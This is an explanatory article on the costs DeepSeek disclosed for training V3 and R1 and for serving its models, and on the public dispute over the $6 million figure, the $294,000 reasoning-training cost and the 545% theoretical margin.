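# DeepSeek's later cost disclosures and the $6 million dispute

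## The $6 million figure and the objection to it

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, is an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. On December 26, 2024, it released V3, a general-purpose language model, with a technical report that put the cost of training at $5.576 million. On January 20, 2025, it released R1, a model that reasons through a problem step by step before answering. A week later, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell almost 17% as investors reacted to the idea that a Chinese firm had matched the best American models for about $6 million. That idea has been disputed ever since. DeepSeek later published the cost and theoretical income of one day of running its models for users, on March 1, 2025, and a cost of about $294,000 for the training that turned V3's base model into R1, in September 2025.

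### The two models

A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first and most expensive stage, pre-training, the developer has the network predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text and corrects the parameters repeatedly. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but has had little practice at answering questions. Two kinds of further training usually follow. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate good answers to example questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Inference means running the finished model to answer users, which is a daily expense separate from the cost of training.

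V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture of experts, which saves a great deal of arithmetic. Its base model, V3-Base, is also the starting point of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company put V3-Base through rounds of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, with rewards for correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The $5.576 million is the cost of V3, not R1.

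### How DeepSeek reached $5.576 million

DeepSeek measures computing work in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip with slower links between chips, made for the Chinese market under US export rules. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each trillion tokens of pre-training took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on this cluster, so the full 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek then extended the amount of text the model can handle at once, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000, and finished with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. To estimate the cost, it multiplied the total hours for all these stages by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

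| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training makes up 96% of the total. The $10,000 for post-training looks surprisingly small, partly because the table omits the cost of developing the internal R1 model that DeepSeek used to generate the reasoning examples for V3's fine-tuning.

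Some commentators suspected that the reported GPU-hours themselves were false. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, tested them in *What went into training DeepSeek R1* using the standard rule that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives roughly 3 × 10^24 operations. An H800 can perform at most 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the 8-bit precision that DeepSeek mostly used, so the reported hours imply that the chips ran at about 23% of their peak, an unimpressive rate. Epoch AI concluded that the hours were if anything high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own scaling formulas and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported number. The token count still has to be taken on trust, because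 outsiders can check the number of parameters in the public model files but not the number of tokens used in training.

### What a rental price measures

The paper that predicted 2.5 million GPU-hours put their cost at $2.9 million, about half of DeepSeek's figure. Nearly all of that gap comes from the hourly price, which works out to about $1.16 in the paper's estimate. The dollar figure is therefore much less certain than the number of GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, DeepSeek's run would have cost $8.4 million.

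Rental pricing is nonetheless a reasonable way to cost a single run. Spread over 2,048 chips, 2.788 million GPU-hours comes to about 57 days, and $5.576 million to about $2,700 a chip. Nathan Lambert, who builds open language models at the research institute Ai2, put the market price of one H100 at $30,000 in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. At $2 an hour, recovering that price would take 15,000 hours of use, or most of two years, and DeepSeek could use the chips for other jobs before and after V3. Charging the full purchase price to one 57-day run would therefore overstate the run's cost. A rental price covers only the run's share, and it allows comparison between companies that own their chips and companies that rent them.

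The figure does not show what DeepSeek paid. DatacenterDynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* pointed out that the company had not rented the servers. At Lambert's price for an H100, a cluster of 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million to buy, before networking, buildings and electricity. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose comments appear in *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, called the $5 million a marginal cost, meaning the extra expense of one more run for a company that already has the cluster and staff.

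### What DeepSeek left out

Directly after the calculation, DeepSeek also stated that the sum covers only V3's "official training" and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment measures what one feature contributes by training two models that differ only in that feature and comparing the results.

The V3 report describes several of these experiments. To test a technique that has the model predict more than one token ahead, DeepSeek trained a 15.7-billion-parameter model with and without it on 1.33 trillion tokens, then a 228.7-billion-parameter model with and without it on 540 billion. It trained a similar set of four models to test a new way of spreading work evenly among the experts. By the six-operations rule, these eight models together took about a tenth of the arithmetic of V3's pre-training. They are only the experiments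 that DeepSeek chose to publish in full. Lambert guessed that all the pre-training experiments for V3 used two to four times the computing in the reported figure, which at $2 an hour would mean roughly $11 million to $22 million. For comparison, he cited Tülu 3, for which his team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before settling on a recipe. His multiple is an informed guess based on the practice of other laboratories, since DeepSeek has not released a count of its experiments.

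The calculation also excludes salaries and data purchases, because it covers only chip time. The final run seems to have wasted little chip time, since DeepSeek reported that it never had to restart from an earlier saved state.

### How the figure became the price of R1

Few people outside the field noticed V3's cost in December. The wider public learned of it a month later, when R1 came out and DeepSeek's app rose to the top of Apple's US App Store. By then, the meaning of the figure had changed in two ways.

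News reports had begun applying V3's cost figure to R1. On January 27, the day of the stock market fall, SiliconANGLE's *Tech stocks tank as Chinese startup DeepSeek stuns AI world* (2025) gave $5.6 million as the reported cost of training R1. McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, wrote that DeepSeek claimed to have made R1 in two months for under $6 million, or 3% to 5% of the reported cost of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* attributed the fall to R1 but then quoted the chips and hours used to train V3. The confusion is understandable because V3-Base accounts for most of R1's cost, but DeepSeek had not yet published a figure for the additional reasoning training.

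News coverage had also begun to treat the figure as the cost of the whole project rather than of one training run. Channels TV's *Nvidia loses nearly 600bn in value as Chinese AI firm jolts shares* (2025) reported that DeepSeek had spent only $5.6 million "developing its model", and contrasted this with the billions that US technology companies had spent on AI. That compares 57 days of chip time with years of spending on buildings, chips, staff and research. Kahn (2025), who covers AI for *Fortune*, explained the reasoning behind the sell-off. Nvidia's processors are one of the largest costs, so if DeepSeek could train rival models at a fraction of the cost, developers might need fewer of those processors.

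In *DeepSeek*, published two days later, the blogger thezvi objected that people were making both errors by treating the price of the chip time for V3's training as the "all-in cost" of R1. He did not blame DeepSeek, writing, "I think we mostly did this to ourselves."

### Baker's objection

The best-known objection came on the day of the crash from Gavin Baker, who manages the Boston hedge fund Atreides Management. McKenna reports that Baker accepted that R1 was real and, by his figures, 93% cheaper to use than o1. But he called the $6 million price tag wildly misleading and quoted DeepSeek's own sentence about prior research and ablation experiments. He argued that a $6 million run can produce a model of R1's quality only if the laboratory has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research and has access to far bigger clusters. Two weeks later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google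 DeepMind, made the same complaint more mildly, telling Bloomberg Television that DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final training round, "a fraction of the total cost", according to Fortune (2025).

Baker is right that $6 million would not be enough to copy DeepSeek. The final run is cheap because the developer has already learned what to run from experiments that the figure leaves out. His figure of hundreds of millions of dollars is weaker. He gave no breakdown, and it is unclear how much of any such sum belongs to V3. DeepSeek had already developed V3's attention mechanism and its version of mixture of experts for V2, the previous model, so the same research served at least two generations, and R1 after them. Baker also repeated the mix-up he was criticizing. The sentence he quoted comes from the V3 report, and DeepSeek never gave $6 million as the cost of R1.

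Baker also claimed that DeepSeek probably could not have trained R1 without access to OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI had in effect paid for some of the work. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers later told the R1 paper's referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3-Base had been trained on whatever AI-written text was already on the web.

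### Comparing one run with another

DeepSeek's defenders answered the charge of deception by pointing out that the company had disclosed the exclusion itself, in the same paragraph as the price. The technology newsletter Stratechery reprinted the passage on January 27 and concluded that nobody could replicate DeepSeek the company for $5.576 million, but the number was plausible for the final run. Lambert, who had called it deceptive to price a model by the market rate of its last run, added a note to his article saying he mostly objected to the public reaction, since DeepSeek had been explicit.

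The more useful part of the reply is that other developers have final runs too. Sean Goedecke asked whether $5.5 million, though little beside the billions that OpenAI spends, is less than OpenAI spends on each training run. For openly released models, the GPU hours are public. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million H800 hours with 30.84 million H100 hours for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time. V3 equaled or beat that model. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, eleven times as many as V3 uses, so V3's design should produce a gap of roughly that size. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) collects figures for several later models. The table below prices all of them at DeepSeek's $2 per GPU hour, which probably understates the cost of H100 and H200 hours, since DeepSeek assumed that price for the H800.

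| Model | Parameters | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 30.84 million (H100) | $61.7 million |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | about 6 million (H200) | $12 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 2.788 million (H800) | $5.6 million |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | 120 billion, 5 billion active | 2.1 million (H100) | $4.2 million |
| Olmo 3.1 | 32 billion | about 1.4 million (H100) | $2.75 million |

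These figures show that a final training run costing single-digit millions of dollars is ordinary for an efficient model. They are not a ranking, because the models differ in quality and date. DeepSeek's accounting is not unusual either, since the $2.75 million listed for Olmo also works out to $2 per GPU-hour.

There is less evidence about the cost of the closed American models. The most direct came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who disclosed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3's run was about four to nine times cheaper, whereas the headlines had implied a factor of hundreds. Amodei argued that even this saving fit the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, and he judged V3 to be about a factor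 of two behind the leading US models, so a run eight times cheaper than theirs of a year before would have been on trend. He had an interest in the argument, as a competitor and an advocate of stricter chip export controls, and his key number is vague. But he took DeepSeek's $6 million at face value, as the cost of one model, and disputed only the comparison. Baker's objection also undermines the headline but not DeepSeek's own table.

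At the end of January 2025, DeepSeek had still not disclosed the cost of R1's own training or what it had spent in total to be able to train such models. Amodei thought R1's training was "probably very cheap" once V3 existed, and Epoch AI estimated about $1 million from the details in the R1 paper. *How DeepSeek Did It*, a later account of the company's methods, still listed R1's training cost as unknown. Outsiders' guesses at the total ranged from Baker's hundreds of millions to the estimate in SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* of about $1.6 billion for servers alone.

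## How the $294,000 for R1 was calculated

On September 17, 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). A table in the supplementary information lists the cost of R1's reasoning training as $294,000. The January version had no cost figure, according to a Reuters report that CTV News published as *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

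### From V3-Base to R1

The $294,000 covers two models. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero, an experimental model, and then used its output to help build R1.

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek took V3-Base and applied reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and a program gave each answer a reward, such as 1 for a correct result in mathematics and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scores each answer against the rest of its group:

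score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one scores about −0.6 and becomes less likely. The more common algorithm, proximal policy optimization, uses a second model, usually about as large as the first, to evaluate progress. GRPO doesn't need that second model, which saves a good deal of memory and computing. It works only if the base model sometimes produces a correct answer. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who refereed the paper, explained in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that there is no learning signal when every answer in a group is wrong.

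R1-Zero was strong at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between Chinese and English. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and built R1 in four steps:

1. It collected R1-Zero's answers to thousands of questions, kept the correct and readable ones, had V3 and human annotators polish them, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the result.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on this model, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
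3. It had the improved model answer a larger set of questions and kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole collection.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

### The sum

DeepSeek's table has three items, all priced at the same assumed $2 per GPU-hour as V3.

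| Item | Chips and time | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The arithmetic is correct. 512 chips running for 198 hours is 101,376 GPU-hours, and 512 running for 80 hours is 40,960. DeepSeek rounded both to the nearest thousand. The text describes R1's run as "about 4 days, or roughly 80 hours", but four days is 96 hours. Using 96 hours would raise the total to about $311,000, so the discrepancy makes little difference.

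DeepSeek spent more than two-thirds of the money on R1-Zero, a model that few people use. It did not say how the $82,000 for R1 was split among the four steps, but nearly all of it must have gone on reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning set in step 3 holds 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on it two or three times. At the speed of V3's pre-training, that would take around 2,000 GPU-hours and cost about $4,000.

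The table also shows two errors in accounts of the training. Reuters reported in one story that R1 cost $294,000 and that DeepSeek had trained it "for a total of 80 hours" on 512 chips. Those hours account for only $82,000 of the cost, because they leave out R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data. The other error is a count of 648 GPUs, apparently a misprint of "64*8", which is how DeepSeek wrote 512, without the asterisk. With 648 chips, the two runs and the data would have cost about $370,000.

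### What the $294,000 leaves out

By far the largest omission from the $294,000 is the cost of training V3-Base. Adding the $5.576 million for V3 gives $5.87 million, the total in *Sorry, but DeepSeek didn't really train its flagship model for $294,000*. The reasoning training makes up 5% of that total, which is $10,000 too high for R1 alone because it includes V3's own post-training. The total also covers only the final runs for both models.

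According to the supplement, DeepSeek used A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to prepare for experiments with a model of about 30 billion parameters, and the results gave it the confidence to scale up. The supplement gives no hours for this work, and the table counts only H800s. CTV News reported that this was the first time DeepSeek had acknowledged owning A100s, which the United States barred Nvidia from exporting to China in October 2022. Chinese companies could buy them legally before then, so owning them does not show that DeepSeek broke the rules. US officials had made a more serious allegation in June 2025, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of the newer H100 obtained after the ban. Nvidia responded that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

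The table also leaves out failed experiments. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers became repetitive as they grew longer, and their scores on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, did not meaningfully improve. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after moving to models of 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters. It also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning instead of final answers, and a search method inspired by the game-playing program AlphaGo, but used neither in the end.

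DeepSeek did not publish the cost of any of these trials, but it described one large experiment in enough detail to suggest their scale. It put a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with 512 answers per step, to test whether a smaller model could learn to reason without help from R1. R1-Zero's training also lasted about 10,000 steps, and V3-Base uses 37 billion parameters for each token. If the batches and answer lengths were similar, this experiment took almost as much computation as R1-Zero, the most expensive item in the table. DeepSeek ran it to compare methods rather than to build R1, but a few trials of that size would have been enough to double the $294,000. The reasoning training would still have cost far less than V3.

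The $294,000 also excludes the cost of staff and data. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style and checked the examples that a language model then produced from their work. DeepSeek also had to assemble tens of thousands of questions with answers that a program could check, including 7,655 programming problems for which it created its own tests. The company may also have bought some data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes a company statement that it obtains proprietary datasets from outside providers, though the statement does not mention R1.

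### How close the outside estimate came

Epoch AI's early estimate of about $1 million was more than three times the figure DeepSeek later published. Epoch AI started from the January paper, which implied about 8,000 training steps for R1-Zero and answers averaging about 4,000 tokens. The paper did not give the number of answers per step, so Epoch AI borrowed the settings of an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each, which brought the total to about 2 trillion tokens. It counted eight operations per active parameter for each token because V3's attention mechanism needs extra arithmetic on long answers. The result was 6.1 × 10^23 operations, which would cost about $1 million if the chips ran as efficiently as in pre-training.

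That estimate was for R1-Zero alone, which actually cost $202,000. Epoch AI thought R1's own reinforcement learning might cost as much again, but it kept $1 million as its total estimate because the true batch size could easily have been smaller. It thought the estimate was about equally likely to be too high or too low.

Epoch AI calculated that R1-Zero would need seven or eight days to generate its answers one token after another, and the run took just over eight. But Epoch AI also assumed that DeepSeek would use the 2,048-chip cluster on which it had trained V3, and DeepSeek used a quarter as many chips.

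Epoch AI's guess about the batch size was probably much too high. In the Qwen experiment, DeepSeek used 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 answers per step instead of 65,536. If it did the same for R1-Zero, the model generated only about a hundredth of the tokens that Epoch AI assumed, and the chips ran at perhaps 1% or 2% of their peak speed, compared with 23% in pre-training. Such a low rate is plausible for this kind of training because the model writes long answers token by token, the slowest answers delay the rest, and DeepSeek moved models in and out of the chips' memory between stages. Epoch AI seems to have overestimated both the amount of computing and the efficiency of the chips, and the two errors partly canceled out. Its estimate shows that a cost well below that of V3 was plausible, but it is weak evidence for $294,000 in particular.

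### What peer review checked

Scientific American reports that, in response to peer reviewers, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human, and added technical details about its training data and safety. Kambhampati said DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand" by submitting to review, allowing others to verify and improve its algorithms.

None of this is an audit of the cost. Nature published the supplement, including the cost table, "in the format provided by the authors and unedited". A referee can check that 512 times 198 is about 101,000 and that eight days is a believable length for such a run, but would need the cluster's records to confirm that the run took 198 hours. Neither Scientific American nor Science News mentions such a check.

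Outsiders also cannot verify the cost by repeating the training and timing it, because DeepSeek released the finished models but not the training data. In the post *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a researcher in AI governance who published a critique of the R1 study complains that the supplement gives detailed counts of the mathematics and coding problems but does not explain where they came from or how DeepSeek collected them. In the critique, the researcher also questions the paper's claims of cost-efficiency and the review process. Other laboratories have reproduced the general method, which is good evidence that it works but does not confirm what DeepSeek spent on it.

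### Did DeepSeek save money by copying other models?

Gavin Baker, the hedge fund manager, suspected that R1 depended on OpenAI's models, and media reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on those models' output. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. It can save a great deal of money, because the developer does not have to pay for the trial and error that produced the answers. Distillation worked well in DeepSeek's own tests. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on examples generated with R1 scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 47.0% for the Qwen model that went through 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

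DeepSeek denied to the referees that it had done this with OpenAI's models for R1. In the supplement, it says that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic data from OpenAI. But it had noticed that some of the web pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", so V3-Base may have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly.

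To support its denial, DeepSeek described an experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The base model could not have seen the OpenAI model's reasoning, yet after about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the standard version with ordinary post-training. This shows that the method can improve reasoning without examples from OpenAI's reasoning model, but it does not prove that DeepSeek used no such examples for R1, a much larger and better model.

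The outside experts whom Scientific American consulted mostly accepted DeepSeek's denial. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found it "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, could not be completely certain, but thought that other laboratories' replications showed DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's examples. The cost table also supports the denial. Its largest item is the $202,000 for R1-Zero, which learned to reason by trial and error, and DeepSeek would have had little reason to pay for that run if it had already copied the reasoning from OpenAI. Anyone can download R1-Zero and confirm that it exists, but the cost figures come only from DeepSeek.

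The doubt about V3-Base is harder to dismiss, and V3 accounts for 95% of the $5.87 million. Kambhampati's point about reinforcement learning applies here, since R1-Zero could improve only because V3-Base's guesses were already good. Science News notes that AI-written text in V3-Base's training data may have helped. How much money this saved is unknown, but the advantage was not unique to DeepSeek, because any company that collects text from the web now collects some written by AI.

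Accusations of deliberate copying have continued. Rowe (2026), in *Anthropic Alleges DeepSeek, MiniMax Trained Models With Claude*, reported Anthropic's claim that a campaign by Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September 2026, a US government advisory accused six Chinese companies of similar practices, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. In October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reported allegations that DeepSeek had trained newer models on the output of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra did not exist when DeepSeek trained R1, so these allegations could affect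 the true cost of its newer models but not the $294,000.

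## The cost of serving the models and the 545% theoretical margin

DeepSeek's other disclosure, *Day 6*, is a March 1, 2025 post on the code-sharing site GitHub. It describes the system that serves V3 and R1 to users and gives the system's cost and theoretical income for the 24 hours from noon on February 27 to noon on February 28. The post ended a week in which DeepSeek released some of its software each day, and it became known for its "cost profit margin of 545%".

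### How DeepSeek keeps the cost per token low

To generate a new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from its memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If the chip serves many users in a batch, it reads the parameters once and applies them to everyone's next token, so a larger batch makes each token cheaper, up to a point.

A mixture-of-experts model benefits less from this, so V3 becomes cheap to serve only when a great many people use it at once. Each layer of V3 has 256 experts, which are small sub-networks, and sends each token to only 8 of them. In a batch of 32 tokens, an expert therefore receives one token on average, and the chip reads all of that expert's parameters to process it. Larger batches use more of the experts. At large batch sizes, according to Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025), the system may have to read close to the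 full 671 billion parameters, instead of the 37 billion that one token needs.

DeepSeek had enough users, and it spread the experts over many chips so that each chip had little to read. It uses separate groups of chips to process input and to write answers. Each input group has 32 chips with 9 experts per chip, and each answer group has 144 chips with 2 experts per chip. Either way, a group holds 288 experts rather than 256, because DeepSeek adds 32 duplicates to share the load. Every chip also holds one expert that handles all tokens. This arrangement causes heavy traffic between chips, so DeepSeek hides the delay by splitting each batch in two and computing one half while data for the other half is in transit.

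The other large saving comes from a cache. Each new message in a conversation arrives with the whole conversation so far, most of which the model has already processed. DeepSeek keeps the intermediate results on disk and reuses them. On the day its figures cover, 56.3% of input tokens were in the cache.

DeepSeek achieves some of this efficiency by serving each user more slowly. Its models produced 20 to 22 tokens a second for each user, and faster output would need smaller batches. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives a cost of $0.34 per million tokens when each user receives 50 tokens a second. DeepSeek's figures work out to about $0.11, counting input and output together. Part of the difference must come from the type of request, since the SemiAnalysis test used single questions with no earlier conversation to reuse.

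### The cost and income of one day

DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 nodes, or servers, each with eight H800s. It priced them at the same assumed $2 an hour as in its training figures:

226.75 nodes × 8 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

DeepSeek calculated the income by counting every token the two models processed that day and pricing them at R1's rates, as if customers had paid for them all.

| Tokens | Number | R1 price per million | Income |
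|---|---|---|---|
| Input, in the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Input, not in the cache | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total is $562,027. The $73 difference comes from rounding in the published token counts.

Subtracting the cost from DeepSeek's total leaves a profit of $474,955, which is 545% of the cost. Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* called this a "theoretical profit margin" and a record for the industry. But a profit margin normally means profit as a share of revenue, which cannot exceed 100%. Measured that way, the same day gives a gross margin of 84.5%:

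$474,955 / $562,027 = 84.5%

The gross margin is also less sensitive than the cost-profit ratio to the assumed GPU price. At $3 per GPU-hour, the ratio would fall from 545% to 330%, but the margin only to 77%. DeepSeek's decision to count the cost of nodes only while they were serving the models matters less than the GPU price. The service used 278 nodes at the busiest time of day, and at night DeepSeek moved some of them to research and training. A company with no other work for its chips would have to pay for all 278 nodes around the clock, which would raise the daily cost to $106,752 and lower the gross margin to 81%.

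The numbers in the post are consistent with one another. DeepSeek reported that a node processes about 73,700 input tokens or generates about 14,800 output tokens per second. At those speeds, the day's input would require 95 nodes and the output 131, for a total very close to the reported average number of nodes. This is only weak confirmation, since DeepSeek may have calculated the speeds from the same totals.

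Better evidence came from outside the company two months later. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how an open-source software team reproduced the design on 12 nodes of eight H100s. Each node processed 52,300 input tokens and generated 22,300 output tokens a second, which the team considered nearly a match for DeepSeek's system. The team put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, which again implies about $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek's own figures imply $0.30 per million. The team had an easier task, because its inputs were 2,000 tokens long, while DeepSeek's models averaged almost 5,000 tokens of context per output token. The test shows that DeepSeek's serving cost was realistic, but it could not check the income.

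### Why the income was theoretical

DeepSeek said in the same post that its actual revenue was "substantially lower", and gave three reasons. V3 was much cheaper to use than R1. The website and app were free, so DeepSeek earned money only from developers, who paid by the token to use the models in their own software through the application programming interface (API). DeepSeek also gave discounts at night.

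DeepSeek did not say how much each reason mattered, but V3's lower prices alone could not have wiped out the profit. LMSYS described its $0.20 as about a fifth of the official price for DeepSeek's chat model, which puts V3's output at around $1 per million tokens, a little under half of R1's price. If V3 had handled all the traffic at half of R1's prices, the day would have brought in about $281,000, still more than three times the cost. Free use could reduce income much more. To cover the day's cost of $87,072, DeepSeek had to collect at least 15.5% of the theoretical income.

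Some press reports nevertheless extrapolated the day's income to a full year. Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* gave an annual figure of just over $200 million; 365 such days would bring in $205 million.

A Bloomberg columnist was more skeptical. In a column that appeared on Advisor Perspectives as *DeepSeek’s ‘Theoretical’ Profit Margins Are Just That*, the columnist called the transparency "laudable" but noted that the calculation seemed to leave out research and training. The columnist also questioned the income figure. DeepSeek had so many users partly because it charged them little or nothing, and it would probably have received far fewer requests if it had billed everyone at R1's prices. Chinese users also had free alternatives. The search company Baidu had announced a month earlier that its Ernie chatbot would become free.

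This is a serious objection, because DeepSeek took the number of tokens from a mostly free service and the price from a paid one, and no company could count on that much usage at that price. Losing users would also raise the cost of each remaining token, since the system depends on large batches.

### What DeepSeek later earned

The first substantial evidence about DeepSeek's real revenue came in August 2026, when The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* cited two people with knowledge of the company's finances. They put revenue for January to July 2026 at about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million), roughly ten times the figure for all of 2025. That implies 2025 revenue of about 47.5 million yuan ($7 million), which matches the research site Sacra's estimate. The theoretical daily revenue, extended over a year, would be 29 times that 2025 figure.

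Revenue of $7 million a year is about $19,000 a day, less than a quarter of the $87,072 that DeepSeek reported as its cost of serving the models for one day in late February 2025. Traffic that day, a month after R1 made the company famous, may not have been typical of the year, and $2 an hour is not what DeepSeek paid for its chips. But unless serving the models cost less than a quarter as much on an average day, DeepSeek's 2025 revenue did not cover it. Commentators who took the 545% as a sign that the business was already very profitable were wrong.

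The margins reported for 2026 are more favorable to DeepSeek. The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*, which summarizes the same report, gives a gross margin of 82.9% for the API and 44.6% for the company as a whole. The API margin is close to the theoretical 84.5%. As a percentage of cost, the measure DeepSeek used in 2025, profit was 485% for the API and 81% for the whole company.

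The gap between the two margins fits DeepSeek's explanation that free use kept its actual results below the theoretical ones. If nearly all the revenue came from the API, serving paying customers cost about 81 million yuan, and the company's other direct costs were about 182 million, more than twice as much. The free website and app probably account for most of the 182 million, although the reports do not break it down.

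The match with the theoretical margin is partly a coincidence. The 2026 figures cover later models at different prices, and nobody has published how DeepSeek's accounts allocate chip costs to the API. Before August 2026, the company charged $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro, its flagship model, and $0.28 for the smaller V4-Flash, compared with $2.19 for R1. To keep a margin above 80% at those prices, it must have made serving much cheaper. 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026), a Chinese article on The Information's report, attributes the high margin to more efficient infrastructure that lets DeepSeek do the same work with fewer chips. The 2026 accounts show that DeepSeek can sell tokens for several times what they cost to produce, but they do not verify the calculation for R1.

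The API margin is also easy to misuse in comparisons with American companies. OpenAI had a gross margin of 39% in the first quarter of 2026, and Anthropic expected 63% for the year, up from 40% in 2025. Those margins cover whole companies, and DeepSeek's company-wide margin of 44.6% falls between the two. Gross margin also excludes research and training costs, and DeepSeek was still making a net loss.

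### The August 2026 price rise

These figures all predate a steep increase in prices. DeepSeek (2026) announced new API rates that took effect on August 16, with a 50% reduction outside peak hours. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported that at peak times the price of a million output tokens would rise from $0.87 to $3.96 for V4-Pro and from $0.28 to $1.32 for V4-Flash. Anthropic was charging $50 for the same number of tokens from its Fable 5 model. The largest increase, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026), was 1,100%, for cached V4-Pro input. On the day in February 2025 used to calculate the theoretical margin, cached input made up 44% of all tokens but less than 9% of theoretical income.

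DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably". It charges the peak rates during working hours in Beijing, from 9 in the morning until noon and from 2 until 6 in the afternoon, to encourage customers to move work to quieter times.

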